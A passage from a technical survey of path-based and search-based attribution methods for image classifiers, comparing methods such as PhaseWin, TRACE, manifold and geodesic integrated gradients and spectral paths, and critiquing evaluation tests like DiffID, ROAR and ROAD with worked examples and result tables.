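The number of calls grows in proportion to the number of regions if the number of phases stays fixed. To bound the number of phases, Gu and colleagues assume that the regions form blocks of shared evidence, where the first region from a block brings a large gain, later ones add little, and gains diminish across blocks. Each phase then uncovers at least one new block, so the number of phases can't exceed the number of blocks. With further assumptions, including that no block loses all its regions before the search reaches it, they prove that the chosen set nearly meets the usual guarantee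 for greedy selection.

These assumptions don't fit the two-sided objective used in the experiments well. In the example with two redundant regions and equal weights, the first region adds 1 to the objective, and the second also adds 1 because the model's score drops only when both are removed. Later regions from a block can therefore bring large gains even when they contain no new evidence. The theory better suits an objective based on insertion alone.

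Grounding DINO and Florence-2 in this table are models that locate objects in photographs. The calls are averages per image.

| Model and regions | Greedy, insertion | Greedy, calls | PhaseWin, insertion | PhaseWin, calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 50 | 0.824 | 1,736 | 0.799 | 872 |
| CLIP RN101, 50 | 0.653 | 1,737 | 0.598 | 951 |
| ResNet-101, 50 | 0.793 | 1,744 | 0.767 | 908 |
| Grounding DINO, 50 | 0.520 | 2,549 | 0.479 | 537 |
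| Grounding DINO, 100 | 0.546 | 10,100 | 0.514 | 2,853 |
| Florence-2, 50 | 0.768 | 2,548 | 0.762 | 2,184 |

Greedy search makes fewer than 2,550 model calls on the classifiers, probably because the segmentation often returns fewer than 50 regions. PhaseWin roughly halves the number of calls on the classifiers, and reduces it much more on Grounding DINO but hardly at all on Florence-2.

The measurements don't clearly show that PhaseWin's model calls grow linearly with the number of regions. Going from 50 to 100 regions on Grounding DINO multiplies PhaseWin's calls by 5.3 and greedy search's by 4.0, but Gu and colleagues also doubled the window and changed the stopping rule at 100 regions. They cite image captioning results instead, where greedy search took 4,169 calls with one segmentation and 2,932 with another, while PhaseWin took about 1,400 with both. However, the two segmentations were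 also run on different models.

PhaseWin falls furthest short of greedy search when the model has misclassified the image and the search looks for evidence of the correct class. On these images it keeps an average of 87% of greedy search's insertion area, compared with 95% on correctly classified images. On CLIP RN101, the area falls from 0.275 with greedy search to 0.219 with PhaseWin. Gu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to about 13% of the classification images, where a region's early gain poorly predicts its later gain. Without those images, the gap is within 2%. A user who has run only PhaseWin can't easily identify these images, because checking requires running the full search.

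### TRACE: finding a decisive set first

The example with regions A, B and C shows that even exact greedy search can miss the best pair. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, therefore look for a good set of fixed size before they order anything. Their method, TRACE, divides the image into 64 regions and usually looks for a set of 8:

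1. Give every region the same starting weight.
2. Draw 32 random sets of exactly 8 regions, favouring regions with higher weights.
3. Show the model each set on its own and record the target output.
4. Keep the 7 best sets and move each region's weight towards the share of those sets that contain it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been five rounds, then return the best set seen.

The search takes at most 160 calls to the model, although there are about 4.4 billion possible sets of 8 regions. Gu and colleagues assume, but do not measure, that 0.5% of all sets are at least 80% as good as the best and that each round raises the odds of drawing one by half. Under these assumptions, they calculate an 88% chance of finding such a set.

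To get a full order, they arrange the regions in the set greedily and keep the fewest regions from the start of that order that reach 80% of the set's output. The other regions return to the pool, and greedy search or PhaseWin continues from there. In the example with A, B and C, a search for the best pair would start with B and C and so find the better order.

The same paper introduces CoPAIR, which merges the 64 regions into 16 larger groups, tests the groups and pairs of the best ones, and starts the order from the winner. These are the results on correctly classified images:

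| Search | CLIP RN101, insertion | CLIP RN101, calls | ResNet-101, insertion | ResNet-101, calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.668 | 4,080 | 0.841 | 4,080 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 0.685 | 3,580 | 0.848 | 3,730 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.704 | 3,390 | 0.839 | 3,650 |
| PhaseWin | 0.569 | 1,790 | 0.804 | 1,750 |
| TRACE, then PhaseWin | 0.638 | 1,760 | 0.821 | 1,520 |
| CoPAIR, then PhaseWin | 0.669 | 1,670 | 0.815 | 1,490 |

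On CLIP ViT-L/14, starting greedy search with TRACE raised its insertion area from 0.843 to 0.868. In a smaller trial, starting with random regions slightly lowered the insertion area, so the gain depends on which regions come first. On CLIP RN101, CoPAIR followed by PhaseWin matched greedy search with 41% of the model calls. On ResNet-101, neither of the faster combinations matched greedy search.

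TRACE does better than greedy search on insertion but worse on deletion. The deletion area rises from 0.046 with greedy search to 0.072 with TRACE on CLIP RN101, and from 0.130 to 0.142 on ResNet-101. TRACE scores a set of regions only by the model's output when given that set, and never tests the output when the set is removed. Greedy search made 4,080 calls, about two per candidate, which suggests that it used the two-sided objective. Some of the gain on insertion may therefore come from the change of objective rather than from a better search.

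A small set can also be useful without an order. In a test of vision-language models' mistakes about which objects are in a photograph, a single TRACE set corrected 255 of 270 wrong answers from one model and 288 of 300 from another. The user still has to choose the set's size in advance, and two runs can return different sets because the sampling is random.

### From an order to scores

None of these searches requires attributions that sum to the change in the model's output, because the insertion test uses only the order of the regions. Chen and colleagues turn their order into scores with a separate rule. The first region gets a base value, and each later region gets the previous region's score minus the absolute change in G(S) − G(V∖S) when the new region is added to S. The scores never rise along the order, so sorting by them preserves it, but their sum depends on the base value.

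In the example with redundant regions, the order 1, 3, 2 and a base value of 1 give region 1 a score of 1, region 2 a score of −0.8 and region 3 a score of 0.2. The scores add up to 0.4 instead of 1.4, and region 2's is negative although the region never lowers the output.

Crediting each region with the change in output measured when it is added gives the same complete scores as before, 1, 0 and 0.4, and greedy search has already made the model calls needed to compute them. But as with the Salient Manipulation Path, sorting regions by these scores may not reproduce the order in which they were added, because when two regions reinforce each other, the later one can get the larger score. In such cases, a single set of scores can't both add up in this way and preserve the order that did well on the insertion test.

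## 2024 to 2026: Shortest paths and paths close to real data

A search over image regions evaluates the model mostly on photographs with large parts masked. The straight line from a black baseline passes through dimmed copies of the photograph, and the guided path passes through images in which the background is complete but the object is not. Training did little to shape the model's gradients at such unrealistic images, but the path integral gives these gradients as much weight as those at realistic images.

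Some researchers keep the path close to realistic inputs. Others look for the shortest path under a distance based on the model's gradients.

### What a realistic path can fix

Most combinations of pixel values look like static. Realistic images form a small, usually curved part of the input space, called the data manifold. Suppose that all realistic inputs with two features lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes inside the circle. Changing one feature at a time also leaves the circle, as in a step from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0).

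Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. A small step of length s leaves the manifold if its component at right angles to the manifold exceeds s²/τ, where τ is larger the more gently the manifold curves. In the circle example, τ is 1 and the step of 0.1 is entirely at right angles to the circle, so its component of 0.1 far exceeds the limit of 0.01. They argue that the guided path's steps usually leave the manifold because they change some pixels and not others, while a realistic change, such as a shifting edge, alters many neighbouring pixels together. However, the result assumes that the step starts at a realistic input, and a black baseline does not resemble a realistic photograph. The result also doesn't show how much leaving the manifold worsens the scores.

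Even when a path contains only realistic inputs, the scores can depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic ones. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in all realistic data. The models f = x₁ and g = x₂ then agree on every realistic input. The diagonal path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes only through realistic inputs, yet the scores are (1, 0) for f and (0, 1) for g. They differ because each score depends on how the output changes when one feature changes alone, which is unrealistic here. Only the sum of the scores is determined by the model's outputs on realistic inputs.

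### Manifold Integrated Gradients: distance measured in images

*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) builds the path with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress and restore images. The encoder turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, its latent code, and the decoder g turns a code z back into an image. Decoded images tend to resemble the training images, so a path through latent codes decodes to a path through fairly realistic images.

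An earlier method, Enhanced Integrated Gradients, follows a straight line between the two codes. But equal steps in the code can change the image by very different amounts. Zaher and colleagues therefore measure a path z(t) by how much the decoded image changes along it:

L = ∫₀¹ ‖J(z(t)) · z′(t)‖ dt

J is the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of every pixel with respect to every component of the code. The shortest path under this measure is called a geodesic. They approximate it as follows:

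1. Encode the baseline and the input, and place points z₀, …, z_T evenly on the straight line between the two codes.
2. Decode all the points and compute the energy, (T/2) · Σᵢ ‖g(zᵢ₊₁) − g(zᵢ)‖².
3. Move each intermediate point in the direction Jᵀ(zᵢ) · (g(zᵢ₊₁) − 2g(zᵢ) + g(zᵢ₋₁)), which pulls its image towards the average of the two neighbouring images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until progress stalls, for at most 300 rounds.
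5. Compute the usual path integral along the decoded images.

Minimising the energy shortens the path and evens out its steps. For example, the squared lengths of two steps of length 1 add up to 2, while steps of 1.5 and 0.5 cover the same distance but give a total of 2.5. The search improves the path only locally, so it can end with one that isn't the shortest.

The path depends on the autoencoder but not on the classifier, so the method keeps additivity. The path isn't monotone in general, since a pixel can brighten and then darken again as the image forms.

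Zaher and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 37 pet breeds and 102 kinds of flower. For the pets, the largest change in the scores under small changes to the input was 0.17 for the new method, 0.87 for the straight line and 0.42 for Smooth Integrated Gradients, which averages straight-line scores over noisy copies of the image. They also measured infidelity, the squared difference between the output changes predicted by the scores and the actual changes. It was 1.86 for the new method, 7.65 for the straight line and 4.30 for Smooth Integrated Gradients.

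Zaher and colleagues then altered the images to make the straight-line path's heat map resemble the map for a different picture, while keeping the model's output the same. On pet images, the similarity between the maps before and after the attack was 0.86 to 0.91 for the new method, depending on the network, and 0.36 to 0.48 for the straight line. But the attack targeted the straight line, so the result doesn't show how well the new method would withstand an attack designed for it. They acknowledge that such attacks may be possible.

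A more practical difficulty is that they trained their classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original photographs. They also added plain black and white images to the autoencoder's training data so that it could reproduce the baselines. The results therefore describe classifiers adapted to the autoencoder, but most people want to explain a classifier they already have.

### The guided rule in latent space

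Kim and colleagues object that this path ignores the classifier and can still cross regions where its gradients are noisy. Their method, Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients, applies the guided rule to the latent code, using an existing autoencoder and an ordinary classifier:

1. Encode the baseline and the input, and start at the baseline's code.
2. Decode the current code and compute the derivative of the classifier's output with respect to each component of the code.
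3. Select the 5% of components with the smallest absolute derivatives and move them part of the way towards their values in the input's code.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the path has the chosen number of steps, which is 200 by default.
5. Replace the first and last decoded images with the real baseline and input, and credit each pixel with its change at every step times its partial derivative.

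The replacement in step 5 is necessary because no autoencoder reproduces an image exactly. The rule can also keep selecting components that have already reached their target values, so the code may still be far from its target just before the final jump to the real input.

A small derivative in latent space doesn't guarantee small pixel scores, because one latent component moves many pixels and their effects can cancel. The earlier function f = x₁ + 10x₁(x₂ − x₃) shows this on a path from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 1) if one latent component controls x₁ and another moves x₂ and x₃ together. At the start, the derivatives for these components have sizes 1 and 0, so the latent rule moves x₂ and x₃ first and gives scores of (−1, 10, −10). The partial derivatives for the individual pixels are 1, 10 and −10, so the original guided rule moves x₁ first and gives (−1, 0, 0).

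The table shows the insertion area minus the deletion area on ResNet-18, where higher is better. The running times are for the pet photographs.

| Path | ImageNet | Pets | Flowers | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.136 | 0.379 | 0.177 | 0.97 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.363 | 0.189 | 2.17 |
| Iterative Gradient Path | 0.182 | 0.382 | 0.019 | 1.68 |
| Manifold | 0.152 | 0.349 | 0.167 | 46.53 |
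| Manifold-Aligned Guided | 0.271 | 0.464 | 0.239 | 5.10 |

Across these three collections and three networks, the new path did best in eight of nine settings. Its lead over the guided path was large on pets and flowers but small on ImageNet. In a larger run on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the new path scored 0.267 and the guided path 0.253. The new path had a better insertion area (0.343 against 0.321) but a worse deletion area (0.076 against 0.068). Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Grad-CAM and methods that optimise a mask directly still do better on ImageNet insertion.

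The straight line did better than the Manifold path in eight of the nine settings. This isn't a fair test of shortest paths, because Kim and colleagues ran the geodesic search for only 2 rounds, while Zaher and colleagues allowed up to 300. After 2 rounds, the path may still be close to the straight latent line it started from.

On ImageNet, 57% of the new path's points fell in the region that real images occupy inside the classifier, compared with 40% for the guided path. The two paths were almost equally far from the average real image (29.8 and 29.9) after adjusting for how real images vary. The new path is therefore more realistic than the guided path by some measures, but over 40% of its points still lie outside the region of real images.

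Kim and colleagues also treat the classifier's confidence as a sign of realism. The predicted class had an average probability of 5.1% along their path, compared with 2.7% along the guided path. Both averages are so low that the classifier fails to recognise the object along most of either path. Confidence is also a doubtful measure of realism, because a classifier can be confident about a dimmed photograph or an adversarial pattern.

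The results depend on the autoencoder. Kim and colleagues tried four on ImageNet, and the one that reproduced images most accurately gave the worst attributions, scoring 0.233, below the 0.254 that the guided path reached without an autoencoder. The main results used an autoencoder from an image generator trained on ImageNet itself. For medical scans or satellite images, a user might first have to train one.

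An autoencoder could also bias the explanation by smoothing away details that the classifier relies on. Two checks suggest this doesn't have to happen. When Kim and colleagues scrambled the classifier's weights, the new method's scores changed more than those of any other method they tested, so the heat maps don't come mainly from the decoder. In flower photographs where certain species often appear with a watermark, the heat maps highlighted the watermark.

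### Words, graphs and predictions

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. Most points on a straight line between two embeddings don't correspond to any word, so the model never received them in training. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that Sanyal and Ren adapted path integration to this discrete space. Graphs whose edges are either present or absent have a similar problem, because a straight line between two such graphs passes through graphs with fractions of edges. Adding or removing whole edges in sequence avoids this, but the intermediate graphs can still be unrealistic.

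Liu and colleagues don't use a path. They compute a single gradient at the actual text and score each word by how strongly a small change in its embedding could affect the prediction. Across six language models and two text collections, two versions of their method beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the path, because these two versions explain the model's whole prediction or its confidence, while the older methods explain the score of one word. The new scores also measure sensitivity and don't add up to a change in output.

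*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) chooses the path by the model's predictions. The method starts at the input and aims for a prediction that gives every class the same probability, so the user doesn't have to choose a baseline image. It plans the route between these two predictions using the Fisher-Rao distance, a standard distance between probability distributions. The square roots of a prediction's probabilities form a point on a sphere, and the shortest route under this distance follows a great circle on that sphere. Halfway from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5), for example, the prediction is about (0.72, 0.28). The method then adjusts the image in steps so that its predictions roughly follow this route, and integrates gradients along the resulting images. Up to scale, the Fisher-Rao distance is the only one with a certain statistical invariance, but this justifies only the route between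 predictions. Many different images can give the same prediction, so the image path also depends on the step limits and smoothness penalties. Across six ImageNet networks, Martino and Tschiatschek report their clearest gain on a measure called Magnitude Aligned Scoring, and competitive results on the area measures.

### Geodesic Integrated Gradients: distance measured by the model

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, also look for a shortest path, but they need no autoencoder. They measure length using the gradient of the model they want to explain:

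L = ∫₀¹ |∇f(γ(t)) · γ′(t)| dt

The quantity inside the bars is the output's rate of change, so L is the total amount by which the output rises and falls along the path. If the output rises from 0 to 3 and then falls to 2, the length is 4. Salek and Enguehard call the shortest path the path of least resistance and infer that it avoids regions with steep gradients.

The formula doesn't support this inference, because moving at right angles to the gradient adds no length, however steep the gradient is. A path's length is at least the change in output, and it equals that change whenever the output never reverses along the path. In the running example, f = x₁²·x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 2), every monotone path has length 2. In the three-feature example from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the output rises steadily along the straight line, so it is already a shortest path, despite its scores of 1, 5 and −5.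 Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that shortest paths aren't unique where the model is flat, but with two or more features, ties can occur anywhere.

Their algorithms use other quantities that do penalise steep regions. For inputs with few features, they sample points, connect each one to its nearest neighbours, and weight each connection by its length times the size of the gradient along it. A standard route-finding algorithm then finds the path with the lowest total weight. In the running example, this path goes up the edge x₁ = 0, where the gradient is zero, and then follows the earlier steepest-descent path in reverse, so it gives the same scores as that path.

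Images have too many pixels for this, so the second algorithm starts from the straight line and shifts its points. It is meant to minimise the distance from the line plus a multiple β of the gradient's size. The printed formula subtracts the gradient term, which would reward steep regions, but the description makes clear that the term should be added. The algorithm fits a probability distribution over the shifts and takes its average as the path. Salek and Enguehard describe this path as a heuristic approximation. They also add a penalty to keep its ends from drifting away from the baseline and the input.

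For the first experiment, they trained a small network to separate two crescents of points in the plane. The output is nearly flat except at the boundary, but straight-line scores vary a lot between points on the same crescent, depending on how the line crosses the boundary. To compare methods, they ranked the points by the sum of their absolute scores and measured the share of the top half that the network assigned to the upper crescent. They repeated this at different noise levels and took the area under the resulting curve. The maximum is 0.60, and a random ranking gives about 0.30.

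| Method | Area |
|---|---|
| Geodesic, nearest neighbours | 0.531 |
| Hiding one feature at a time | 0.520 |
| Geodesic, shifted line | 0.504 |
| Straight line | 0.487 |
| Guided | 0.361 |

This test doesn't check how a method divides the credit. If no scores cancel, the sum of their absolute values is the size of the change in output, so the ranking follows the network's output. A method that gave all the credit to the horizontal feature would do extremely well.

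The second experiment used 100 photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2012 collection and the network ConvNeXt. Hiding the highest-scoring pixels lowered the predicted probability more with the geodesic method than with the straight line or the guided path (areas of 0.27, 0.21 and 0.20), while a random ranking gave 0.16. The geodesic method also did better on a second measure, based on the odds of the class, scoring 1.44 against 1.25 and 1.18. Salek and Enguehard give no confidence intervals. The geodesic method took about 840 seconds per photograph, the straight line 1 second and the guided path 5.

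One photograph shows black jets. A straight line from a black baseline gives them no attribution because their pixels never change. The geodesic method highlights them, but its path must brighten a black pixel and then darken it again to give it any attribution, so the pixel's entire score comes from changes that the straight line doesn't make.

### Does a shortest path prevent cancellation?

Salek and Enguehard support their method with a new axiom, no-cancellation completeness, which requires

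|a₁| + … + |aₙ| = |f(x) − f(x′)|

Together with ordinary completeness, this means that no two scores can have opposite signs. The guided path aims to keep total credit small, and the axiom makes that a strict requirement. It also rules out the large offsetting scores that the concentration principle can reward. They claim that a path satisfies the axiom if and only if it is the geodesic. The theorem assumes that f has continuous derivatives, that the path is smooth, that the gradient along the path is zero only at isolated points, if anywhere, and that a geodesic exists.

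The function f = x₁ − x₂ from (0, 0) to (2, 1) meets all these conditions. It is additive, so every path gives scores of 2 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 3, but the output changes by only 1, so no path satisfies the axiom. The straight line is still a shortest path, because the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 along it, giving it a length of 1, and no path can be shorter. A geodesic can therefore give scores that partly cancel.

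The converse fails too. For f = x with a single feature, a path that goes from 0 to 2 and then back to 1 still gives a score of 1, so nothing cancels between features. But its length is 3, while the shortest path has length 1.

The proof instead defines a geodesic as a path that always moves parallel to the gradient. If such a path never reverses, every feature's credit has the same sign and nothing cancels, so this part of the argument is correct. But a path that follows the gradient from the baseline usually doesn't reach the input. For x₁ − x₂, the path stays on the line x₂ = −x₁ and never reaches (2, 1). The converse also fails under this definition. In the running example, every monotone path avoids cancellation, including the straight line, which moves in direction (1, 2) while the gradient points in direction (4, 1).

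The theorem is therefore false as stated, and the axiom doesn't single out a path. Salek and Enguehard suggest adding a small multiple of ordinary distance to their measure, which would remove the ties. For x₁ − x₂, this makes the straight line the only shortest path, and its scores are still 2 and −1.

The axiom also conflicts with older axioms. Completeness and the dummy axiom give (2, 0) for the function x₁ and (0, −1) for −x₂, so additivity requires (2, −1) for their sum. The negative score is useful because it shows that raising x₂ lowers the output. Likewise, in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the dog's pixels may lower a classifier's score for "cat", and an explanation without negative scores would hide that.

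### Faithful to the data or to the model

The two kinds of distance can give different scores for the same model. In the running example, suppose that realistic inputs lie on the curve x₂ = 2x₁². A path along that curve gives scores of 1 and 1. If realistic inputs lie on x₂ = 2√x₁ instead, the scores are 1.6 and 0.4. The function, baseline and input are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the data.

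This dependence makes sense for someone who wants to know how a feature contributes as ordinary inputs form. It is harder to defend in an audit of the model, because two auditors with different autoencoders could reach different conclusions. Salek and Enguehard argue that a path based on data may hide a model's flaws, while one shaped by the model's own gradients can expose them. However, Kim and colleagues found watermarks using a path through an autoencoder, which shows that such a path can also expose flaws.

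A path based only on the model can pass through unrealistic images, since small gradients don't guarantee realism. Salek and Enguehard propose combining the two distances. Kim and colleagues already combine the two ideas by taking the images from an autoencoder and the order from the classifier's gradients. Adding the distances together would require choosing how much weight to give realism relative to avoiding steep gradients, and neither the data nor the model determines that weight.

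## 2026: How the candidate paths compare in quality and running time

The results so far come from different networks, photographs, baselines and versions of the tests, so figures from different papers can rarely be compared directly. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* compares nine path methods, including the new one it proposes, on the same photographs and networks. Kim and colleagues, who also proposed Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients, presented the paper at the data-mining conference KDD in 2026.

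### The spectral path

Spectral Integrated Gradients adds the broad structure of an image before its details. It treats the difference between the input and the baseline as one grid of numbers per colour channel, and uses singular value decomposition to split each grid into a sum of simple patterns. Within a pattern, every row is a multiple of the same row. A pattern's singular value measures its strength, and the path adds the strongest patterns first.

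For example, take a black baseline and an image of four pixels, with brightnesses 5 and 2 in the top row and 2 and 2 in the bottom row. The grid splits into two patterns:

| Pixel | Pattern with singular value 6 | Pattern with singular value 1 | Final brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4.8 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Top right | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 |

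The rank of a grid is the number of simple patterns needed to build it. Kim and colleagues want each intermediate image to differ from the baseline by a grid of rank k or less and, within that limit, to be as close as possible to the final image in squared error. By the Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem, adding the k strongest patterns to the baseline produces such an image. In the example, using the first pattern alone leaves a squared error of 1, and no other single pattern leaves a smaller one.

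Adding a whole pattern in one jump would make the sum of gradients inaccurate, so the method fades each pattern in. If σᵢ is the singular value of pattern i and σ₁ is the largest, pattern i begins to appear at

sᵢ = (1 − ω) · (1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

and is complete at sᵢ + ω. The overlap parameter ω lies between 0 and 1. At ω = 1 all the patterns fade in together, which gives the straight line, and near 0 each pattern appears almost at once, in order of strength. At the default of 0.4, the first pattern in the example fades in between 0 and 0.4, and the second between 0.5 and 0.9.

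The path depends on the input and baseline but not on the model, so the method is additive and its steps can run in parallel. The path isn't monotone, because the top right pixel rises to 2.4 and then falls back to 2.

Kim and colleagues also claim that the spectral path preserves symmetry, but their proof covers only whole images. It shows that if mirroring a picture never changes the model's output, then mirroring both the picture and the baseline also mirrors the scores. The symmetry property in the 2017 argument for the straight line concerns two interchangeable features, and the spectral path violates it. Suppose the model multiplies the brightness of the top right pixel by that of the bottom right pixel. Both pixels go from 0 to 2, and swapping them doesn't change the output, yet the spectral path gives them scores of 0.8 and 3.2, while the straight line gives them 2 each.

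Kim and colleagues stress that the rank criterion justifies how they build the path but does not show that its scores are faithful to the model. The theorem is about reproducing pixels, and a classifier may rely on a faint detail that contributes almost nothing to the squared error, so the case for the path depends on the test results.

### Insertion minus deletion

Kim and colleagues' main measure is DiffID, which Yang and colleagues introduced together with Local Path Integration. DiffID is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better. Both tests show the network odd, partly altered images. If their oddness shifts both curves equally, the subtraction cancels the shift. Yang and colleagues admit that the cancellation is incomplete, since the two tests use different altered images.

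Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score also partly offsets a bias towards smooth heat maps. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) reports that blurring a finished map improves its insertion score but worsens its deletion score.

In the three-feature example from Hama and colleagues, a different ranking scored better on each of the two tests. DiffID gives the Shapley order, 1, 2, 3, a higher score (0.167) than 1, 3, 2 (0.133). It favors the Shapley order whenever features interact only in pairs and both tests use the same replacement values, for the same reason that equal weights made the greedy region search follow that order. DiffID is therefore not a neutral way to compare methods that divide credit differently.

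Kim and colleagues used three photo datasets (ImageNet, flowers and pets) and three networks (ResNet18, VGG16 and InceptionV3). The first three columns show DiffID for ResNet18, and the last shows the average over all nine combinations of dataset and network.

| Path | ImageNet | Flowers | Pets | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.1589 | 0.1769 | 0.3790 | 0.2877 |
| Guided | 0.2507 | 0.1891 | 0.3634 | 0.3041 |
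| Iterative Gradient Path | 0.1824 | 0.0193 | 0.3823 | 0.2755 |
| Salient Manipulation Path | 0.2880 | 0.2751 | 0.4655 | 0.3536 |
| Blur | 0.3122 | 0.2629 | 0.5462 | 0.3902 |
| Spectral | 0.3422 | 0.2533 | 0.5210 | 0.4066 |

The spectral path leads in seven of the nine combinations. The other two are on ResNet18, where the Salient Manipulation Path leads on flowers and the blur path leads on pets. The spectral path's average lead over the straight line is large, but its average lead over the blur path, from 2020, is only 0.016.

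The comparison leaves out the group's own Manifold-Aligned Guided path. In the group's other 2026 paper, that path scored lower on the pets and flowers collections than the spectral path does here. The straight line's scores on both collections are the same in the two papers, so the set-ups were probably the same.

Further experiments show that a coarse-to-fine order isn't enough by itself. Kim and colleagues replaced the singular patterns with three standard ways of separating coarse from fine detail. The average DiffID was 0.351 for a Laplacian pyramid, 0.335 for wavelets and 0.273 for a discrete cosine transform, which is below the straight line's score. Fading the singular patterns in gave 0.405, while switching them on abruptly, which is closest to what the rank theorem describes, gave 0.312.

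DiffID hardly changes as the overlap parameter ω rises from 0.3 to 0.5, but on pets with ResNet18 it drops from 0.518 at ω = 0.5 to 0.363 at 0.6. Kim and colleagues suggest that the path has become too similar to the straight line by then, but the straight line itself scores slightly higher, at 0.379. The drop may instead occur because, above 0.5, the weakest patterns start to appear before the strongest one is complete.

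### Retraining the network

When a network loses accuracy on images with missing pixels, the cause may be the lost information or the images' unfamiliar appearance. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tries to separate the two with Remove and Retrain (ROAR), the kind of retraining test that Jeon and colleagues used. The tester removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, then trains a new network on the modified training images. Lower accuracy on the modified test images indicates a better attribution method.

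Kim and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10. After they removed half the pixels, following the spectral path's ranking, the new network reached only about 30% accuracy. The spectral path also had the lowest area under the accuracy curve of all the methods.

Retraining makes the altered images familiar to the network, but if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. Yang and colleagues object that the test then measures a different network from the one the scores were meant to explain.

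ROAR results for the same path also vary widely between papers, which makes them hard to compare. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that networks kept their original accuracy on CIFAR-10 until 70% of the pixels were removed in the order given by Integrated Gradients. Jeon and colleagues found that removing 10% in that order reduced accuracy to 39.7%.

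Another problem is that the new network can learn from the shape of the removed regions. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good attribution highlights the object, and the test removes it, but the new network can infer the answer from the position of the gap. Accuracy stays high, so the good attribution scores poorly. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this leak on CIFAR-10 in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. With one variant of Integrated Gradients, a network given only the positions of the missing pixels reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% on full images.

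### Filling the holes

Rong and colleagues' alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), fills in the missing pixels instead. It estimates each one as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving the four direct neighbours twice the weight of the diagonal ones. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise. The filled image looks natural enough that the tester can keep using the original network.

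Attribution methods should rank similarly whether the most or the least important pixels are removed first. When Rong and colleagues filled holes with one fixed colour and retrained, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.01). With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61, or 0.58 without retraining. Testing one attribution method took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. The filling relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, so it works only for images, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out.

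Kim and colleagues report the result of removing the least important pixels first minus the result of removing the most important first. Higher is better, and all the figures are for ImageNet:

| Path | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.151 | 0.207 | 0.213 |
| Guided | 0.176 | 0.196 | 0.256 |
| Iterative Gradient Path | 0.142 | 0.244 | 0.218 |
| Salient Manipulation Path | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.187 |
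| Blur | 0.252 | 0.277 | 0.303 |
| Spectral | 0.267 | 0.301 | 0.310 |

The Salient Manipulation Path does worse than the straight line on all three networks, although it did much better on DiffID. It still scores better than the straight line when the most important pixels are removed first (0.050 against 0.069 on ResNet18, where lower is better), but worse when the least important are removed first (0.170 against 0.220, where higher is better). The search therefore seems to find some decisive pixels but rank the rest badly. This fits the earlier suspicion that much of its lead on DiffID came from matching the insertion and deletion tests.

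ROAR and ROAD are both biased toward blurred heat maps, and neither retraining nor filling removes this bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished heat maps before running the tests. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD.

A solid hole destroys more of a picture than scattered missing pixels do. On photographs of birds, removing a random half of the pixels and retraining left accuracy at 71%, while removing one random rectangle of the same area lowered it to 28%. Neither removal used the network to choose which pixels to remove. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth each method's maps are alongside its score.

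Kim and colleagues describe the maps from their spectral method as coherent and those from the Salient Manipulation Path as speckled, so smoothness alone would favour their method on both tests. Blurring every method's maps by the same amount before testing would help show how much of the gap depends on smoothness.

### Finding the object

Localization tests avoid altered images altogether by checking whether high scores fall on the labelled object. Kim and colleagues used the pointing game and two measures of overlap. One compares the highest scores with an outline drawn by the segmentation tool SAM 2, and the other compares the scores with ImageNet's hand-drawn boxes. These are averages over the three networks:

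| Path | Pointing game | Overlap with outline | Overlap with box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.584 | 0.197 | 0.481 |
| Guided | 0.604 | 0.199 | 0.437 |
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | 0.581 | 0.194 | 0.497 |
| Salient Manipulation Path | 0.532 | 0.183 | 0.362 |
| Blur | 0.648 | 0.217 | 0.484 |
| Spectral | 0.669 | 0.232 | 0.492 |

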